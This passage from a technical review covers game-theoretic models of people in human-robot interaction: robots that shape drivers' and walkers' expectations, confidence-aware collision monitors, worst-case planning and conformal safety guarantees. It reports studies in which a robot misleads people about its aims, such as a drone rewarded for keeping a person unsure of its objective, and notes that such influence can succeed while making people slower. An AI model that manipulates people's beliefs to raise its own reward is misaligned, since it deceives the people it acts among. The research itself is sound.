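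Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers balance a pole on a simulated cart, together with a virtual robot. In five trials the robot helped throughout, and in five it began by pushing the pole off balance. In the second kind, participants spent significantly more of the time at the controls, and the pole stayed upright for less of it. That alone doesn't show that the robot changed anyone's beliefs, because people would also step in to stop the pole from falling. The questionnaire is better evidence. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright dropped from 5.60 to 3.45. Participants were mistaken about this, but they felt that they understood the robot about equally well in both conditions. The robot followed simple rules inspired by the trusting model, so the study did not test whether the model predicts people's choices.

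### Influence that wears off

If people correct their beliefs with experience, such a robot should gradually lose its advantage. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, using a simulated automated car that tried to slow other drivers down. The car treated every encounter as a new game in which it moved first and the driver best responded. It assumed that drivers wanted a high on-screen score, which rewarded progress and penalised crashes.

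Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched clips online and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the car 36 times, at an intersection, on a highway and at a roundabout. At first the car got many of them to slow down. By the last encounters, online participants passed it significantly more often, and the drivers got significantly further along the road. The drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. The online group showed no significant change at the roundabout, where few people had yielded at first.

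The score did not change during the experiment, so the car's model of the drivers' objective was probably as good at the end as at the start. But drivers' expectations of the car did change, and the model did not represent them. A fixed model of how people respond became inaccurate within a dozen encounters at each location.

Sagheb and colleagues therefore add the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the rule by which she changes strategy in response to the car to the model as hidden quantities. The rule can change too. For example, she may slow down the first few times the car cuts in and later speed up to keep it from cutting in. The car keeps a probability distribution over both quantities and accounts for the later effects of its actions when choosing them. Solving this problem exactly is rarely practical, so designers have to simplify it.

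One simplification controls a drone that crosses a room while a person carrying blocks walks across its path. The drone is rewarded for speed and safety, and also for keeping the person uncertain about its objective. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Eleven people each crossed paths with this drone 25 times, and 25 times with one that always gave way at the same distance. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from people.

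In a driving study with 20 people and 30 encounters per location, a car that used a fuller solution of the model still slowed people down at the end, while two simpler cars had lost their influence. One of the simpler cars added random noise to its steering and speed, so erratic driving alone did not preserve a car's influence. Participants found the car with the fuller solution the hardest to predict.

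Soltanian and Zhang's cars avoided collisions by making their objectives easy to guess, and all of them gained when neither side misjudged the other. This drone was competing to go first, and it won by hiding its objective. Sagheb and colleagues count influence as successful when it raises the robot's reward, so a robot can succeed by that measure while making people slower and less sure of what it will do.

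### Tracking what a person expects

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that tracks a person's changing expectations instead of trying to control them. The name stands for adaptive theory of mind, after the psychological term for working out what others think and want. The planner solves the game as it assumes the person imagines it. In this game, each side has a top speed and a preferred distance, and the robot's values are those the person expects, which may differ from its real ones. The solution contains her path and the path she expects the robot to take. The robot uses only her path, as a prediction, and a separate planner decides its own movement.

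After each step, the planner compares both predicted paths with what happened and corrects all four numbers, using the same type of filter as LUCIDGames. If the robot keeps further away than the model assumed the person expected, the model raises the distance she expects next time. It may then predict that she will walk closer and more directly.

Liao and colleagues first tested this on simulated people whose behaviour changed from round to round. Over 15 rounds at a narrow doorway, the simulated person at first gave way, then cooperated, and finally pushed ahead. A robot that predicted the person with the particle model of walkers came within half a metre of them, which counted as a collision, in 7 rounds. With AToM, the robot waited when it needed to and reached its goal sooner. In two other scenarios, AToM was the only method whose predictions improved over the rounds. None of the other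 four methods could adapt, so the tests are clearer evidence for the value of adapting than for the value of modelling beliefs.

The error in the path that the person expects of the robot would shrink even if people's beliefs were not improving, although the researchers interpret it as a sign that they were. The filter corrects the expected path using observations of the robot, so it would learn the robot's habits even if the person was looking at her phone. The model in effect assumes that she learns about the robot as fast as the filter does, which can only be tested against her own movements.

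Ten people with no experience of the robot then walked through a real doorway 20 times each as it approached, with no collisions. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but was giving way by the end. The robot became quicker whenever somebody behaved consistently. The study included no comparison robot, so it can't show that tracking expectations was the reason. A robot that predicted each person would do what they did last time would have been right about the first participant in nearly every later round, and about the second in most.

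## A robot that checks its model of the driver at a roundabout

A robot can keep its game model of a person and still guard against the model's mistakes. It measures how well the model explains her actions and becomes more cautious when the fit is poor. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety monitor based on this idea, tested on a simulated automated car that merges into a roundabout as a person drives towards the entry.

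A safety monitor leaves the driving to the car's planner until a collision is about to become unavoidable, then takes over. To know when, it computes an unsafe set, which contains every combination of positions, headings and speeds from which even the best driving could not prevent a collision in the next two seconds if the other driver did the worst she could. The traditional version allows her any manoeuvre her car can physically perform. In effect it models her as a player whose objective is to crash, which is wrong for nearly everybody but errs on the side of caution.

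A made-up example shows the drawback. Suppose she is 20 metres from the entry and driving at 8 metres per second. If the monitor allows for acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, she could cover 24 metres in two seconds, so the car has to stay out. If it allows for only 1 metre per second squared, she could cover at most 18 metres in that time, and the car can merge.

### Inferring the driver's role and rationality

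Tian and colleagues use a model of the driver to narrow that range. The model is a Stackelberg game, and the driver may take either role in it. As a follower, the driver picks a good path given the car's plan. As a leader, she picks a path and expects the car to make room. Her reward covers speed, comfort, keeping to her lane, making progress and avoiding collisions, and the researchers learned the weights from recorded traffic. The probability that she chooses a path $u_H$ is

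$$P(u_H)\propto e^{\beta R_H(u_H)}$$

where $R_H$ is the path's total reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks good paths, like $\lambda$ in the quantal response equilibrium. If one path is better than another by 1 unit of reward, she is 1.1 times as likely to choose it when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 485 million times as likely when $\beta$ is 20.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had given $\beta$ a second meaning. A low value may mean that the person is careless or that the robot's model leaves something out, and in both cases the robot should trust its predictions less. For example, somebody who swerves round a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking and replayed the walks to a simulated drone. When people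 avoided a spill, a drone that kept re-estimating $\beta$ almost always stayed at a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence. However, their model assumes that people do not react to the robot at all, so it can't represent a driver who slows down to let a car in.

Tian and colleagues estimate the driver's role and $\beta$ together. Two roles and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20) give six possible models of the driver, and the monitor updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule from the last two seconds of her movement. It then averages the models' predictions and discards every path with a probability below 0.1 per cent. The hardest acceleration, braking and turning in the remaining paths set the limits of what the monitor guards against.

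If she slows down for the car, the reliable follower becomes the most likely explanation, paths with hard acceleration drop out, and the unsafe set shrinks. If neither role explains her behaviour, the probability shifts to $\beta=0.1$. All paths then look about equally likely, and the limits widen towards everything her car can do.

### Simulated drivers and recorded ones

The table gives the results at the roundabout, with 20 runs for each type of driver. The override rate is how often the monitor took control from the planner.

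| Simulated driver | Override rate, guarding against everything | Override rate, with the model | Gain in the car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Plays it carelessly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |

A lane change on a highway gave the same pattern. No collisions occurred with either monitor, but a monitor that failed in one run out of seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

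Two further tests each removed one part of the method. A monitor that inferred the driver's role but always trusted the model collided in 25 per cent of runs with the driver who ignored the car. A monitor that kept the confidence estimate but modelled the driver as unaffected by the car never collided, but it intervened about as often as one that guarded against everything. Its confidence in the model stayed low because even a cooperative driver did things the model couldn't explain. Modelling the interaction as a game therefore reduced interventions, while the confidence estimate prevented collisions when the game model was wrong.

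Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters between real drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The model-based unsafe set was significantly smaller than the traditional one and flagged significantly fewer encounters as dangerous. On average it was still larger than the set they calculated from what each driver did next. They take this as a sign that it remained safe, but a set that is larger on average may still be too small at some moments. The reward weights also came from the same collection of recordings as the test, and the recorded drivers could not react to the robot.

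### Planning for the worst throughout

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, do not try to detect when the model fails. Their robot treats the encounter as a game in which the person tries to make the robot's cost $J$ as large as possible, and in which the robot has to commit to its plan first:

$$\min_{u_R}\;\max_{u_H}\;J(u_R,u_H)$$

The robot first solves a simplified version of the game, with linear movement and quadratic costs, to get a starting plan. It then repeatedly makes small random changes to the person's actions, keeping those that raise the cost, and to its own actions, keeping those that lower it. It occasionally keeps a change that fails this test, to avoid getting stuck. This method is fast enough to run while the robot moves, whereas computing the exact solution took over an hour in one simulated driving task.

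A designer can restrict the search to actions within a fixed distance of what a model of the person predicts. This resembles the limits that Tian and colleagues compute, except that the distance stays the same when the person departs from the model.

Christie and Losey tested the planner with 24 people, who walked between stations to collect Lego bricks and build a tower while a small drone circled the room. Each participant spent five minutes with this planner and five with an existing method that relies on the simplified game alone. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and participants felt safer. The drone also completed slightly more circuits, though this difference was not significant.

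The study shows that careful worst-case planning does better than a rougher version, but it can't show how much caution hurts performance, because neither drone planned as if its predictions were correct. Some evidence comes from a simulation with up to ten people, in which the robot collided less but took longer paths as Christie and Losey widened the range of actions it considered.

A large safety margin can keep a robot from reaching its destination. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues simulated a robot that meets a person head-on, where the person passes left or right at random. With a fixed margin large enough for the whole encounter, the robot never collided in 100 runs but reached its destination in only 14. When it adjusted its margin to the situation, it collided twice and arrived 78 times.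 When it ignored the uncertainty, it arrived every time but collided in 16 runs.

### Nine correct predictions and one wrong one

A monitor that adapts gains this efficiency by relying on a model that has worked so far, but that reliance can be misplaced. In an example with the same numbers as the doorway, an automated shuttle enters a roundabout every morning in front of the same driver. Giving way costs her 2 seconds. If both go, she loses 3 seconds, but the shuttle's model assumes she loses 10. Normally the shuttle pulls out steadily, and she thinks it is 90 per cent likely to keep going. Going would then cost her 2.7 seconds on average, or 9 according to the model. Both are more than 2, so she gives way, as the model predicts.

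Suppose the monitor uses two levels of confidence, $\beta=0$ and $\beta=20$, and starts by giving them equal probability. At $\beta=0$ the model predicts that she is equally likely to go or give way, and at $\beta=20$ that she will almost certainly give way. Each time she gives way, the odds in favour of $\beta=20$ double. After she has done so on nine mornings, the odds are 512 to 1, and the monitor's estimate of the chance that she will go next time is just under 0.1 per cent. If it ignores anything with a probability below 0.1 per cent, it stops guarding against her going.

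On the tenth morning the shuttle slows for a cyclist, and the driver now thinks the shuttle is only 50 per cent likely to pull out. She would lose 1.5 seconds on average by going, so she goes. The model puts that loss at 5 seconds and predicts that she will wait, even if the shuttle's estimate of her belief is correct.

The monitor detects the change at once, because a single choice that was almost impossible under the confident model moves nearly all the probability to $\beta=0$. But suppose the shuttle has picked up speed again to 5 metres per second and is 4 metres from her path when she accelerates. If it needs half a second to recognise what she is doing, it has 1.5 metres left, but it needs 3.1 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. The shuttle would have started braking in time if its monitor had still allowed for her going.

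Her choices on the first nine mornings revealed too little about her objective to warn the shuttle. The shuttle would have had a better chance with a less consistent driver. If she chose like the careless player in the quantal response example, with $\lambda$ at 2 per second, she would go about one time in five on ordinary mornings. She would then have an 86 per cent chance of going at least once in nine mornings, and one such choice would destroy the monitor's confidence. The monitor that Tian and colleagues built also observes whole paths, so it might detect that she brakes later or less firmly than the model predicts, but not if she gives way just as smoothly as predicted.

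One remedy is to give old evidence less weight over time. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues move the robot's belief slightly back towards an even split, so that it can respond when a person's behaviour changes. If the shuttle moved its belief a tenth of the way back before every encounter, its estimate of the chance that she goes would never fall below about 4.7 per cent. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the shuttle would always guard against her going and gain no efficiency from the model. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would be as exposed on the tenth morning as it would be without this change.

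### What a guarantee assumes

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the condition that the shuttle violated, which they call the inference hypothesis. Before a person does something, the robot must already give a reasonable probability to some type of person who would do it. They prove that if this always holds and the robot solves its game exactly, it can stay safe while ignoring unlikely types. Their robot also plans for how its belief will change, including the chance that a person is deliberately hiding her type. They list Tian and colleagues' monitor among methods without this lasting guarantee. When such a monitor widens its unsafe set again, the robot may already be inside it.

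In the simulation, a car met a person crossing the road, who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and had nine possible destinations. A program trained to cause a collision controlled the person's movements. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in failure, first with the person limited to actions that the robot classed as plausible, then without that limit.

| What the car guards against | Failed, hypothesis holds | Failed, hypothesis broken | Failed or ran out of time, hypothesis broken |
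|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest type only | 40.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Every type that still looks likely | 31.2% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| The same, allowing for how its belief will change | 5.7% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Every type, always | 22.3% | 8.1% | 84.4% |

The car that allowed for changes in its belief was far safer than the others while the hypothesis held, but it failed about six times as often when the hypothesis did not hold. In that case the car that guarded against everything was the safest, but it rarely got past within the ten seconds allowed. It still failed sometimes because neural networks only approximate the solution of a game this large. The belief-based car failed in 0.5 per cent of trials against a person who walked towards a goal with some randomness, so the worst figures describe a determined opponent, not an ordinary pedestrian.

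Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tries to measure how often such monitors fail, using conformal prediction. This statistical method turns results on a test sample into a bound on future errors, provided that future cases come from the same distribution. The car failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated crossings, giving a certified safety rate of at least 97.3 per cent. In 338 of those failures, the car had ruled out something that the person then did. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the car's inference would be correct. If not, the car hands over to a human driver or a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected about 5 per cent of encounters and raised the certified rate to 99.2 per cent. Wrong inference was still involved in 101 of the 107 remaining failures.

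The guarantee covers people who behave like the simulated opponent, and Hu states that it is not a worst-case guarantee. It also assumes that the robot's actions don't change how people behave, which is hard to accept in a game. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) objects to margins calibrated in advance because a new robot plan changes how people move, so the old error rates no longer apply. Its robot simulates people's responses to each plan and recalculates the margin, so the margin depends on the simulator. Gonzales and colleagues likewise calibrated the margins for their crowd tests on simulated people, using a model trained on recordings without robots.

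Calibrating during the encounter avoids some of this. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a robot checks its main plan and a backup plan against error bounds that it keeps updating, and brakes if neither passes. But nine mornings of small errors would also give the shuttle a small error bound.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) makes the required safety margin depend on how uncertain the car is about a driver's hidden characteristic, such as her aggressiveness. In 5,000 simulations of merges and intersections, the car collided in 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of runs, less often than the planners it was compared with. The paper's analysis of performance assumes that the average squared error of the car's estimate is no larger than the variance it reports. A model with the wrong objective breaks that assumption. The car tracks the variance with a Kalman filter, which updates it according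 to how informative the measurements should be and not directly according to whether they match the predictions. The car could therefore become more confident even if a driver kept surprising it, whereas in Tian and colleagues' monitor, surprises lower $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues also give the car a reason to move in ways that reveal what the driver is like. If the shuttle had probed one morning by slowing down while it still had plenty of room to stop, the driver would have gone and the shuttle would have discovered its error safely. But the incentive to probe shrinks as the car becomes more certain, so after nine uneventful mornings the shuttle would have had almost no reason to try.
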